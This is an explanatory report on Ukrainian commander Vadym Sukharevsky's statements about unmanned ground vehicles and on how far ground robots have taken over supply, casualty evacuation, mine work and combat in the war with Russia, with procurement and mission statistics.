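# Vadym Sukharevsky on ground robots and the replacement of soldiers in Ukraine

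## Who is Vadym Sukharevsky, and why did Ukraine turn to ground robots?

Vadym Sukharevsky, a Ukrainian colonel born in 1984, was the first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch responsible for air, sea and ground drones. He held that post from June 2024 to June 2025 and took command of the Marine Corps in December 2026. While he ran the drone branch, he argued that machines should do the most dangerous work of war, on land as well as in the air.

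Ground robots would do this work on land. They are wheeled or tracked vehicles without a crew, which an operator usually steers from a distance. Military writers also call them unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), ground drones or ground robotic systems. Ukraine, which has been fighting off a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, uses them to carry ammunition forward, bring back wounded soldiers, lay mines and attack.

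### From the infantry to the drone branch

Sukharevsky served with the Ukrainian contingent in Iraq in 2004 and graduated from the Ground Forces Academy in Lviv in 2009. Ukrainians know him best for ordering his soldiers to open fire on 13 April 2014, despite instructions not to shoot. He was commanding an airborne company near Sloviansk, a town in the eastern region of Donbas that armed men under the Russian commander Igor Girkin had seized. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-Unmanned Systems Forces commander Sukharevskyi to lead Ukraine's Marines, media reports*, calls his company's shots the first in Ukraine's effort to put down the Russian-backed uprising in Donbas.

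He then built up the 503rd Marine Battalion as its first commander. In March 2022 he took over the 59th Motorised Brigade, which Russian forces had crushed in the Kherson region in the first days of the invasion. In *Personnel revolution in the Ukrainian armed forces*, Ber (2024) credits him with quickly rebuilding it into one of the army's best brigades.

His interest in drones goes back to those infantry years. In Ukrinform's August 2024 interview *All future wars will be unmanned wars*, he recalled telling his men in the spring of 2014 that they could hit far more if only they had a drone. Later, as a battalion commander, he had a drone over every mission, and he says the battalion never fired without one to correct its aim. The drone films where a shell lands and the gunners adjust, so no observer has to go forward to look. In 2017, near Mariupol, his marines and a volunteer unit began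 attacking separatist troops with grenades from the air. He joked then that this was a weapon of terrorism and not of victory, but it worked. When he led the 59th Brigade, it used up an average of 50 to 60 FPV ("first-person view") drones a day. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through the onboard camera, often straight into a vehicle or a person.

Sukharevsky gave this account himself while promoting a new branch, but Ber's profile supports its outline. Ber adds that Sukharevsky's backing allowed the 59th Brigade to create a drone unit called Magyar's Birds in 2022. Its founder was Robert Brovdi.

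In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered a separate military branch for drones. Within days Sukharevsky became the deputy responsible for unmanned systems under the new commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, and on 10 June 2024 he took command of the new branch.

In the Ukrinform interview, Sukharevsky said the Unmanned Systems Forces had air, land and sea components, and were responsible for doctrine, legal support, ammunition, field tests, work with manufacturers and training for all three. He put training first, since a large stock of drones does little good without skilled pilots, and the army had not previously trained officers for this work at an institutional level. His staff had opened a training ground where units practiced combining air strikes, reconnaissance and ground action under heavy electronic warfare, the jamming of the radio links that control drones.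 More than a dozen of the branch's units were already fighting.

The branch never controlled all of Ukraine's drones, though. Most army brigades kept their own drone units, as did the navy, the marines and the National Guard. Sukharevsky could test a ground robot, write the manual for it and press manufacturers to improve it, but he could not order every brigade at the front to use it.

### Dismissal and return

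Zelensky removed him on 3 June 2025, a week short of a year in the job. Militarnyi's *Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces Sukharevsky is to be dismissed* reported that the change had been discussed for several months and that he might be given an army corps. He instead got a smaller post, as deputy commander of Operational Command East, with the task of modernising it.

Sukharevsky wrote on social media that his vision for the branch's future now differed from the leadership's, and that leaving was "an honest and professional decision in this situation" (Mazurenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy appoints new commanders of Air Assault Forces and Unmanned Systems Forces*). Farrell mentions reports that he disagreed with Syrskyi. It is less clear how the two visions differed. Zelensky presented the change as a greater focus on combat and on spreading the experience of the best brigades, which may mean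 that he wanted strikes to come before institution-building. Neither Mazurenko nor Farrell connects the split with ground robots.

Brovdi, a grain trader before the invasion, succeeded Sukharevsky. Brovdi's unit had grown from a company in 2022 to a brigade by 2024. Sukharevsky had helped create that unit, so a quarrel over whether drones mattered seems unlikely.

Ukrinform's *Зеленський погодив призначення Сухаревського командувачем морської піхоти ЗСУ* (2026) reported that Zelensky approved Vadym Sukharevsky as commander of the Marine Corps on 4 December 2026. Zelensky gave him three tasks: keep up the marines' morale, bring in more technology and supplies, and prepare new active operations. Sukharevsky had held the eastern deputy's post during what Farrell describes as more than a year in "de facto wilderness", and his fortunes changed after Zelensky replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi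 in the summer of 2026. MilitaryLand's *Vadym Sukharevsky*, an entry in an online register of the Ukrainian military, is out of date in describing him as a commander "in reserve".

### How a ground robot works

Most of these vehicles are less independent than the word "robot" suggests. A camera on the vehicle transmits video of the way ahead to an operator, who sends commands by radio to steer, stop or fire. If either the video or the commands are cut off, the vehicle stands still in the open.

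The operators need hiding places too. When a reporter for Washington Monthly (2026) visited a strike unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade late at night, he switched off his phone to avoid revealing the position. The operations room was deep inside a darkened building.

Keeping a ground robot connected to its operator takes a lot of effort. Rises, woods and houses block the signal to an antenna near the ground, while a drone in the air would still have a clear line to its pilot. Jamming makes this worse. The Lowy Institute notes that crews still need backup radios, airborne relays and workarounds for lost signals, and that developers are working on autonomous navigation.

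The main types differ by job, though crews can often refit one chassis for another:

- Cargo robots carry ammunition, water, food and other supplies to forward positions.
- Evacuation robots carry a wounded soldier back to a place where medics can treat him. Together with cargo runs they make up the largest share of missions, just under half by one Ukrainian officer's count in The Insider.
- Mine-laying robots belong to a wider group of engineering machines, some of which clear mines instead.
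- Armed robots carry a machine gun or grenade launcher, which the operator aims and fires from a distance.
- One-way robots carry explosives and blow up with their load. The press calls them kamikaze robots.

The roles of ground robots are loosely defined. A photograph in Meduza (2025) shows Ukrainian sappers on a night raid near Myrnohrad in November 2024 with a ground robot carrying explosives they could detonate remotely. Other vehicles carry jamming equipment or launch FPV drones.

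### Why land is harder than air

By the spring of 2024 flying drones were everywhere at the front and ground robots were still rare. Chapple (2024), in *Ground Drones*, a report for the broadcaster RFE/RL, put the question to Michael Boyle, a Rutgers University scholar who has written a book on drone warfare. Boyle's first reason was terrain. A flying drone meets few obstacles, but a ground robot has to move fast over broken ground under fire, and a ditch or a coil of barbed wire that a soldier could hop over will stop many of them. (Mud, which Boyle does not mention, does the same for much of the spring and autumn.)

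His second reason was cost. Armies send flying drones worth a few hundred dollars on one-way missions. A ground vehicle large and advanced enough to cross a cratered field is too expensive to throw away, which makes a secure radio link more important, because losing the link can mean losing the vehicle.

The earlier ground robots in Chapple's report were mostly disappointing. The Soviet Union used "teletanks", ordinary tanks with radio control, when it invaded Finland in 1939. Their controllers had to steer and aim without video, and the tanks reportedly last fought in 1942. Germany built thousands of Goliaths in the Second World War. These were tracked demolition charges about the size of a bumper car that trailed a control wire. They were slow, and gunfire stopped them easily. Russia sent its Uran-9 robotic tank to Syria in 2018, where it reportedly did so badly that an officer judged it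 at least ten years from being ready for battle.

Video has since solved the teletank's worst problem, but ditches are still an obstacle. One answer is to change the ground. The Lowy Institute quotes a prediction that Ukraine's trenches will have to become wider and smoother, with better cover from above, so that robots can use them.

By April 2024, Brave1, the Ukrainian government body that steers private inventions towards the army, had received more than 200 designs for ground robots and had tested 50. Its head, Nataliia Kushnerska, told Chapple that these machines were among its top priorities.

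### The kill zone and the shortage of infantry

Two pressures made the effort worthwhile. The first was the kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front where drones watch and strike almost anything that moves. Soldiers in forward positions still need water, ammunition and batteries, and the wounded still need to be evacuated. Trucks are easy targets, so people have had to carry loads over the last stretch on foot, which makes routine errands about as dangerous as fighting. The walk gets longer as the zone grows, and Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025) describes the zone as still expanding in all directions. Evacuation is especially dangerous. Kushnerska said soldiers had told Brave1 that many of their losses came while they were moving the wounded.

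Flying drones took over some of these jobs first. In 2023 and 2024, heavy bomber drones flew supplies across the Dnipro River to Ukrainian troops holding a small bridgehead at Krynky. Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that this operation began the systematic use of unmanned systems for supply. But most of these drones can't lift a badly wounded soldier, while a ground vehicle can carry one lying down.

Ukraine also turned to ground robots because it was short of soldiers. Russia has the larger army, and WMKY's *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role* (2026) still described Ukraine as outnumbered in June 2026. Ber warned in February 2024, just after Sukharevsky's promotion, that new commanders and a new drone branch would not add to Ukraine's fighting strength unless the government also enforced another wave of mobilisation and industry mass-produced drones.

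The drone branch was also short of recruits. When Ukrinform asked Sukharevsky in August 2024 whether many people were willing to join, he answered, "Not enough." But he pointed out that someone with a bad back or knees could be useful there, which is seldom true of the infantry.

### Two meanings of "replacing soldiers"

People who say robots will replace soldiers may mean one of two things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

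They may mean task replacement, in which a robot does a task that a soldier used to do. Kushnerska's example was a vehicle that could replace the three to six soldiers needed to carry one casualty away from the front. If the vehicle makes the trip, those soldiers do not have to cross the kill zone, and the claim is true for that trip whether or not the army shrinks.

Or they may mean that the army needs fewer soldiers to do what it does now, which can be called manpower replacement. This is a much larger claim than the other one and doesn't follow from it. If a carrying party of four gives way to a robot with a crew of three (one to drive it, one to repair and charge it, and one to fly the relay that maintains its signal), four people are spared the walk. That matters a great deal, but the work still takes only one fewer person. Even then, the army may not need fewer soldiers overall, since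 the bearers were probably infantrymen who also had a trench to hold and will go back to holding it.

Unmanned systems also require a lot of unseen labour. Sukharevsky bristled when Ukrinform suggested that drone operators have an easier war. He described pilots who go for weeks without proper sleep, resoldering circuit boards and preparing ammunition by hand.

The two meanings are linked through casualties. If robots reduce losses on supply runs and evacuations, the army needs fewer recruits to replace casualties, even if every unit keeps the same number of posts. How many fewer depends on what share of losses happens on those missions and on whether the robots get through.

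The two claims therefore need different evidence. Counts of trips, tonnes and evacuated soldiers can show that robots have replaced soldiers in specific tasks. To show that robots reduce the number of soldiers needed, units would have to hold the same ground with fewer people. That depends largely on whether a machine can do the infantry's most basic job, which is to stay in a position day and night and stop the enemy from taking it. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point accepts a large role for ground robots but says they "do not replace manned maneuver". According to the analysis, soldiers are still necessary, and robots let them move and stay supplied under constant observation.

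## What did Sukharevsky say robots should do, and by when?

The Kyiv Independent's *Deputy Commander* (2024) reported that on 25 February 2024, two weeks into his job as deputy commander-in-chief, Sukharevsky told a forum in Kyiv that the army wanted to use drones to strengthen its existing weapons, not to replace artillery. In UNN's *Sukharevsky*, a news agency report of the same speech, he described the future drone units as "a reliable support arm for our combat brigades". His goal for the year was to meet Russian forces with drones and make them give up attacking. Neither report includes any comment from him on ground robots.

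### The end-of-2024 date

Sukharevsky brought up ground robots seven weeks later, on 13 April, at a ceremony for a postage stamp celebrating Ukrainian-made weapons. Tyshchenko (2024), in *1,200 km is no limit*, relayed his remarks from Interfax-Ukraine. He said that "dozens, even hundreds" of ground robots were already in use at the front, that the army was creating new units for them within its drone forces, and that the results of their work would be evident by the end of 2024.

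No other date from Sukharevsky for ground robots has come to light. This one is modest, since a new unit could meet it with a few months of successful supply runs. Wikipedia paraphrases the remark as a hope that ground robots would be in widespread use by the end of the year, a much bigger forecast that does not appear in Tyshchenko's report. Ground robots were probably a small part of the speech, since the Kyiv Independent's *Drone deliveries to front line this year already 3 times higher* (2024) covers the same ceremony and discusses only air and sea drones.

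Other officials were bolder that year. On 12 March Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, announced that Ukraine would mass-produce robots to lay and clear mines, carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded and operate attack drones. He said in the Kyiv Independent's *Minister* (2024) that their main purpose was to minimise human involvement on the battlefield. Oleksii Bezhevets, the defence ministry's spokesman on recruitment, thought ground robots might start replacing soldiers in the most dangerous work as early as the end of 2024, according to Obozrevatel (2024). Sukharevsky named the same date, but promised only that some new units would have something to show by then.

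### A rule for combat and mines

That spring, Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi in *A Conversation with Ukraine's Deputy Commander-in-Chief* that the army had set up the core platoons of its flying-drone companies in late 2023 and was now adding platoons and companies for ground robots. The plan to replace soldiers with robots therefore began by creating posts for soldiers, a few dozen in each platoon and roughly a hundred in each company.

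He also said that as a brigade commander in 2022 he had used a one-way ground robot "with great success". According to him, it had caused a stir on Russian social media, and the Russians were only now trying to copy it. He did not say what the robot hit or how many he sent, so his account shows little more than that he tried the idea early. Still, it is the only known case of him describing his own use of a ground robot in an attack.

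Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that unmanned systems exist above all to save soldiers' lives. "If a robot can engage in combat or interact with mines, it should," he said.

The key word in that sentence is "can". Under the rule, a commander should not send a person where a machine could do the job, and this covers fighting as well as mines. The rule doesn't include an estimate of how many jobs machines could do, or how soon. In the spring of 2024, ditches and lost radio signals still stopped many ground robots, so a commander could have followed the rule faithfully and still sent infantry nearly everywhere. With better robots, the same rule would require him to use machines for more jobs.

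### What others said for him

Two days after Sukharevsky took command of the new branch in June 2024, Maria Berlinska, a veteran who runs a centre supporting aerial reconnaissance, described its purpose on the radio. She said he had presented a list of tasks, from recruitment and training to what the robotic units should look like. People disagreed about the priorities, she said, but everyone shared the philosophy that "robots come first, then people."

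In Hromadske Radio's *The task of the new forces is to replace the infantryman* (2024), Berlinska said that a single ground robot could do most of an infantryman's tasks, including delivering cargo, evacuating the wounded, keeping watch, giving covering fire, and laying and clearing mines. The aim was to replace the infantryman as far as possible and pull people back from the front line.

Berlinska did not attribute the slogan or the list to Sukharevsky. She was giving her own account of a view she thought everyone shared. The programme she described for ground robots was fuller than anything he had said by then, which may be why it is tempting to credit him with it.

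Sukharevsky himself had a different emphasis that summer. He told The Economist that military operations still depended on combined arms, meaning infantry, armour, artillery and others working together, and that "other kinds of troops will continue to be just as important". Gizmodo's *Ukraine's Drone Czar Is a 'Warhammer' Guy*, which is mostly about his model soldiers, quotes the remark. This view is compatible with sending robots first wherever they are able to go, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that a ground robot can already do most of what an infantryman does.

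### The price of a machine and the value of a life

Sukharevsky made his most sweeping forecast on 31 August 2024, in his interview with Ukrinform. He argued roughly as follows:

1. The price of an unmanned system is out of all proportion to the value of a soldier's life.
2. After this war that will be obvious to every government, "from North Korea to the United States".
3. All states will therefore separate their soldiers from the fire.
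4. So unmanned systems will wage all the wars that follow.

He called this his subjective opinion and gave no date for it. He said the open question was how systematically institutions would prepare for projects on that scale.

The first step is strong, even for ground robots, which cost far more than small flying drones. Suppose a $15,000 robot is lost on one supply run in three, so each run costs an average of $5,000 in machines. If the robot replaces four soldiers who would each have a 2% chance of dying on the way, it prevents an average of 0.08 deaths per run, or one death for every $62,500 spent. These figures are invented and leave out the risk to the robot's operator, but most governments would still think the robot worth buying at ten times that cost per death prevented.

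Sukharevsky told Ukrinform that a brigade lost about six reconnaissance quadcopters on an average day of fighting, and that over a hundred brigades were fighting, which comes to more than 600 a day. (He had told Kabachynskyi that a brigade lost six in daylight and about as many again at night.) He said these losses were part of why the war was so expensive, but that anything that could save soldiers' lives had to be on the battlefield.

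Comparing the prices of a robot and a soldier only matters when both can do the same job. If a robot can carry ammunition but cannot clear a cellar, its low price is a reason to use it for carrying ammunition but not for clearing cellars. Whether wars can be fought without infantry therefore depends far more on what machines will be able to do than on what they cost. To get from lower prices to a war waged by unmanned systems, Sukharevsky must also assume that machines will become able to do nearly all of the work, and he did not argue for this in the interview.

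The second step is also doubtful. North Korea turned out to be a poor example, because within a few months its government sent thousands of its infantry to fight for Russia. A state that puts a low value on its soldiers' lives, or has more soldiers than robots, may choose differently at the same prices.

Almost all his examples involved aerial drones. He answered doubters by pointing to the Middle East, where a coalition had helped Israel repel one attack by Shahed drones, while Ukraine faced such attacks every day. The Krynky supply operation he praised also relied on aerial drones. His only comments on ground vehicles were that his branch was responsible for the land component and that "robotic platforms" had developed alongside jamming equipment while he led a brigade in 2022.

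Sukharevsky still saw a role for people. He did not have enough recruits, and his pilots were not getting enough sleep. He called the drone operator "the brain, the hands" of the system and said that the operator worked without rest to provide for the front line and its foot soldiers. Perhaps by "unmanned" he meant only that soldiers would fight from further away. That would make his forecast much easier to believe, but an unmanned war might then need about as many soldiers as before.

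### From hundreds to thousands

In an interview with Radio Liberty published on 3 February 2025, Sukharevsky summed up his branch's work in 2024, giving results for aircraft: more than 220 operations deep inside Russia, more than 3,500 drones launched, and over 15 Russian air-defence systems destroyed by one unit in two months. On ground robots, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine launches 3,500 drones in deep strikes on Russia* (2025) only paraphrases him, in one clause, as saying that Ukraine was developing their use in combat. His remark in the same interview that there was "a long road ahead" was about naval drones.

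This report contains little about units that were supposed to have shown results by then, although a news summary of a long interview will naturally focus on strikes on Russia.

Later that month, he estimated in an interview with Reuters that thousands of ground robots were operating on the front lines, so that fewer soldiers had to go to dangerous areas for logistics or combat. Reuters published the interview on 5 March as *NATO armies unprepared for drone wars, Ukraine commander warns* (2025).

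Ten months earlier he had spoken of dozens or hundreds, so by his own estimates the number had grown at least severalfold. Both figures are a commander's round numbers, with no indication of how he counted. It is also unclear whether "thousands" meant robots in use on a given day or all those that units had received and not yet lost. The two counts could differ widely because these robots often break down or get blown up.

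The second half of the statement is the nearest he came to claiming that robots reduce the need for soldiers. As Reuters paraphrased it, the claim was about how many soldiers have to enter dangerous areas. This is task replacement, and the claim does not cover how many soldiers the army needs in total.

Many flying drones by then had software that steered them to the target after the pilot had picked it out through the camera, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. In the same interview, Sukharevsky said he believed at least half of Ukraine's front-line drone units were using such systems to some degree. He said a human still had to make the decision to strike. He was talking about drones in the air, but he probably didn't think armed ground robots should have more freedom.

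By April 2025 he was making larger claims. He told the news site RBC-Ukraine that in any future major war one swarm of drones would fight another while people only observed and adjusted. According to dev.ua's summary of the interview, *Drones are not just weapons. They are the new currency of security*, he also said that his branch now performed "not support, but strategic tasks". Fourteen months earlier he had promised the brigades a support arm. Observing and adjusting sounds like a smaller role than deciding on each strike, and he does not seem to have explained how the two are compatible. The achievements he cited were again drone strikes, and the summary does not mention ground robots.

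### Supply, evacuation, mines and assault

Sukharevsky gave his clearest list of jobs for ground robots in September 2025, after his dismissal, when he was a deputy regional commander. *Frontline Technology Innovation* (Sukharevsky, 2025), the slides for his talk at a technology symposium in Fayetteville, North Carolina, lists three jobs: resupply, engineering and medical evacuation.

By then Sukharevsky was definite about supply. He said the kill zones were 20 to 50 km deep and that crewed vehicles faced "unacceptable risks" there. In his division of the work, flying drones bring urgent items such as blood, medicine and spare parts, while ground robots bring ammunition. He listed supply and evacuation by drones and robots in high-risk areas under the heading "What Worked", and claimed that they reduced losses and sped up deliveries, but gave no figures for either.

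The same slide lists evacuating the wounded under fire as a task for ground robots. This is Sukharevsky's earliest known statement about moving casualties by ground robot, although Fedorov and Berlinska had both named the task in the first half of 2024. In August 2014 fellow soldiers carried Sukharevsky himself, unconscious, from a fight with Russian regulars near the village of Krasne. He had a bullet wound in the leg and concussion from a grenade.

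His words on mines are vaguer. The phrase "interact with mines" in the English version of Kabachynskyi's interview could mean laying or clearing them, and "engineering tasks" in the slides could cover both. He was specific only about clearing, saying that unmanned demining drones open paths through minefields so that infantry and vehicles can move more safely. He did not say whether these drones fly or drive. There is no direct statement from him that ground robots should lay mines, although Fedorov and Berlinska both included mine-laying in their lists.

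The record is weakest on whether Sukharevsky thought ground robots should carry out assaults. The evidence that he did is the one-way robot of 2022, the rule that a robot able to fight should fight, and two paraphrases from early 2025 that include the word "combat". But his slides on attack cover only aerial drones, with FPV drones striking armour and fortifications and swarms reaching hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Slides are terse, and he may have said more through his interpreter in Fayetteville. Still, if he had thought ground robots were about to storm trenches, he would probably have included it in the slides for a talk on military innovation.

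Under "What Didn't Work", Sukharevsky wrote that large, slow platforms were too vulnerable and had only a limited niche. He almost certainly meant big aircraft rather than ground robots, which are also slow, because he was referring to dense air defences. The remedies he recommended also apply on land: backup radio channels, fibre-optic cables that cannot be jammed, software that can handle a lost link, and machines cheap enough to lose.

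None of these statements by Sukharevsky covers holding ground. Oleksandr Borniakov, a deputy minister for digital transformation, addressed it on 13 September 2024, two weeks after Sukharevsky's interview with Ukrinform. He said that, by analysts' estimates, one to two kilometres of trench took about 70 people, and that robotic systems could potentially replace half of the military personnel on the front line. *Robots might replace half of frontline troops, Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry says* (Myshakova, 2024) reported that he was describing a concept still being tested at training grounds. No comparable statement by Sukharevsky has come to light from his year in command or from the fifteen months between the Fayetteville talk and his appointment to the marines.

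## Did the robots arrive on time, and have they taken over supply, evacuation and mining?

Sukharevsky had said the new ground-robot units would show results by the end of 2024. There were results by then, but most came from a few keen brigades working on their own initiative. The army had only begun trials that summer. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat*, the defence ministry said in February 2025 that the military was still forming the units, although robots were already carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded and firing on Russian positions.

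Estimates of how many robots the front received in 2024 vary widely. Fedorov told Reuters on 2 December that Ukraine had bought "several thousand ground platforms" that year, according to *Ukraine to Deploy Drone Swarms and Thousands of Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Litnarovych and Frolova, 2024). The Modern War Institute puts deliveries at 2,000. But Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025) reported that the state had supplied almost none, and that a government plan for 10,000 had apparently failed. In the second half of 2024 the defence ministry signed six contracts for ground robots, worth about $2.4 million in total. At $20,000 each, roughly the price of one Ukrainian demining robot, that would buy about 120 machines.

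Fedorov may have been counting earlier contracts, purchases by other state bodies or robots still on order. A total of about 2,000 seems plausible if volunteers, private investors and the brigades paid for most of them. Tencore, which makes the popular TerMIT robot, said it had delivered hundreds.

Early in 2025, commanders told Ukrainska Pravda that robots had evacuated dozens of wounded soldiers and carried tonnes of cargo. In December 2024 the National Guard's Khartiia Brigade had sent dozens of flying drones and ground robots against Russian positions in the Kharkiv region, probably one of the first attacks of its kind. The first training centre for ground-robot operators opened at about the same time, with money from volunteers. Brave1 had cleared 50 models for military use, but front-line units regularly used only 20–30% of them.

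Sukharevsky's date was right if a few successes count as results, but perhaps a year too early as a forecast about the units the army was then creating.

### Plans, contracts and deliveries

In the first quarter of 2025, the ministry signed 31 contracts worth about $145 million, sixty times the value of the six contracts it had signed in the previous half-year. On 18 April 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, said the ministry would sign contracts for 25,000 robots in the first half of that year, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*.

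| Year | State plan | Contracts signed | Robots delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 | 6 in the second half, worth $2.4 million | About 2,000 |
| 2025 | 15,000 | 31 in the first quarter, worth $145 million | 15,000 |
| 2026 | 25,000 in the first half | 19 by spring, worth $250 million | No figure |

The delivery figures come from the Modern War Institute, and its figure of 15,000 for 2025 is doubtful. Fedorov described 25,000 robots as twice what Ukraine had procured in all of 2025, which implies about 12,500. Brigades and charities may have bought the other 2,500. But the ministry had planned to supply exactly 15,000 that year, so someone may have reported the target as the number delivered.

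It is also unclear whether the ministry had contracted all 25,000 robots by the end of June 2026. The $250 million it had committed by spring would buy half of them at $20,000 each, though a simple cargo robot may well cost less.

### Missions

The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots grew quickly, from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026. Those 167 units carried out 9,072 missions in March, but that was still only 54 each on average, or fewer than two a day.

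The defence ministry's monthly counts, as the news site 24 Kanal relayed them, then rose much faster:

| Month of 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

The total was almost 140,000 missions by the end of September and just over 171,000 a month later, or about a thousand a day along the whole front in October.

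*Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) explained that units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-awareness software, and earn points they can exchange for drones, jammers and more robots. This gives units a good reason to record every trip, so some of the growth may reflect more complete records. Someone seems to check the entries, since the ministry first reported 25,143 missions for August, the figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and later lowered it by seven. Most of the fourfold rise is probably real, given how many robots the state was buying.

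More importantly, the counts leave out failures. A robot that hits a mine on the way to a trench earns no points, and these figures don't show how many robots set off but never arrived.

### Supply

Farrell reports that the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. (This is hard to square with the officer's count in The Insider, which gave supply and evacuation together just under half. He may have been describing a different period, or counting differently.)

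On a typical run, soldiers load the robot with ammunition, food and water at a safer spot in the rear, and an operator drives it forward by video. In early 2025 it drove up to 10 km. Ideally the robot unloads itself on arrival, because otherwise someone has to leave cover to do it. If it survives the trip back, it can go out again the same night.

Ground robots save soldiers a lot of carrying. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carry up to 450 pounds, or about 200 kg. Vasyl Korenovskyi, a veteran and now a director at the robot maker RoverTech, told UNITED24 Media that moving 500 kg to a position could take ten soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kg each. His company sells robots, but the arithmetic is sound. A robot that delivered 500 kg three times in a night would replace thirty such trips on foot, while its crew stayed under cover.

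In early 2025 Ukrainska Pravda asked three commanders of robot units and a Brave1 expert to score the army's skill at each job. Supply got 5.5 out of 10, tied with one-way attacks for the highest score. One unit described a robot that got stuck in mud during a mission. The crew sent a second robot with a winch to pull it out. The first robot got away, but the Russians destroyed the second.

Grass, snow and sand can also stop a robot, but manufacturers considered communications the harder problem. Crews can now use Starlink satellites, radio, fibre-optic cable or an airborne relay, but they still lose contact. The Modern War Institute blames Russian jamming and Ukraine's own, which sometimes cuts off Ukrainian robots. Even when Starlink works, the connection can be slow enough to degrade the video, making it hard to judge the depth of a ditch.

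Fedorov wants robots to carry all front-line supplies eventually. Parts of the front are already close, if the Modern War Institute is right that robots handle 80% of supply in the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90% in Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, two fiercely contested towns in the Donetsk region.

Neither figure describes the army as a whole. The 3rd Assault Brigade is far ahead of most because it has its own research laboratory and designs its own robots. In the two towns, the share may be so high partly because trucks could no longer get in. Robots' share of supply rises when other deliveries stop, so soldiers who receive 90% of their supplies by robot may still be receiving too little. The figures do show that robots can be the main means of supply where other vehicles cannot get through.

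In November 2026 the National Guard presented a car-sized robot that can haul 1.5 tonnes or evacuate three casualties at once, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger*. The robot does not yet have a combat record.

Farrell's list of robot missions does not include taking fresh soldiers to their positions and bringing tired ones back. The kill zone has stopped ordinary vehicles from making these trips, so soldiers apparently still have to walk, even where robots bring them water. UNITED24 Media reports that in some sectors, getting to the front line can be more dangerous than holding it.

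### Casualty evacuation

Evacuation scored only 3 out of 10 in early 2025. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who ran the robot service of the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, said his people used a robot only when a human team would certainly be killed on the way, and had rescued a couple of dozen people like this. An officer of the Khartiia Brigade with the call sign Mathematician also called robot evacuation a last resort. He said every attempt by his unit had saved a life, but once the robot began to stall while carrying a man with an injured leg.

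Delays are more dangerous in evacuation than in ammunition supply because a bleeding soldier often can't wait an hour. Mathematician wanted a separate, expensive evacuation robot with suspension good enough to keep the wounded from being shaken or thrown out, and a much better communications link than the basic one on an FPV drone. Yabchanka added that it should be enclosed and able to survive a bomb dropped from a drone.

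Some later robots come closer to this. The 1st Medical Battalion used one called Maul to bring back a soldier from behind Russian lines. The robot drove through repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast, and the man survived inside its armoured capsule. The Modern War Institute says he was 64 km inside Russian-held territory, which would mean a round trip of at least 128 km. It seems more likely that the whole journey was 64 km.

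Evacuations are still much rarer than supply runs. In November 2026 the National Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, reported that the Guard had used flying drones and ground robots to deliver almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and evacuate 499 soldiers, some of them dead (Ukrinform, *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів*). At 200 kg a load, 6,200 tonnes would take 31,000 deliveries, or about sixty for every person evacuated. Flying drones carry less, so the true ratio is probably higher.

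Robots have not removed the need for armoured ambulances either. Ukraine is 80% short of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation, and a company that builds both told Mukhina (2026), in *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*, that robots complement armoured vehicles but do not replace them. The company profits from selling armoured vehicles, but its point is reasonable because a typical evacuation robot has no medic on board to tighten a tourniquet. The robot can carry a casualty through the most dangerous few kilometres, but after that he needs a vehicle with a medic in it.

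The Modern War Institute reports a claim by Ukraine's General Staff that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%, but does not give the period, the units or the baseline. Robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded can only prevent losses on those trips. If a brigade suffers 40% of its casualties on these trips, and robots take over three quarters of the trips, its casualties fall by 30%. That could be true where the kill zone is deepest, but it would be a surprising average for a whole army that also loses soldiers to shelling, bombs and assaults on its trenches. The words "up to" also suggest that 30% is a best case.

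### Laying and clearing mines

Crews often lay anti-tank mines with cargo or one-way robots, which were built for other jobs. They load the robot with mines, drive it to the chosen spot, drop the mines on the ground and bring the robot back. Some models carry up to 20 mines a trip. Laying mines on the surface is crude but quick, and no sapper has to be there.

Clearing mines is harder because the standard is higher. Mathematician pointed out that people will walk on the road afterwards, so a partly cleared road has no value. His unit tested a Ukrainian robot that pushed a mine trawl, a device meant to set off mines in its path. Two of the 15 anti-personnel mines exploded, and the others scattered or ended up on the robot. Mine clearance scored 4.5.

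RoverTech's Zmiy, the $20,000 demining robot, is a more developed machine. The Modern War Institute credits it with clearing 7,000 square metres a day and keeping pace with infantry at 4 km an hour. At that speed, the robot could cover 7,000 square metres in less than an hour by driving 3.5 km along a lane two metres wide, so the daily figure presumably allows for repeated passes and repairs. The institute doesn't report how many mines the robot misses.

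The evidence that robots have taken over mining is much weaker than for supply. The ministry's monthly totals do not list mining separately, and both Farrell and UNITED24 Media include it among the less common uses. Pivnenko reported 143,000 mine and engineering barriers, but this figure again combines aircraft and ground robots, and "engineering barriers" could include barbed wire.

### How long a robot lasts

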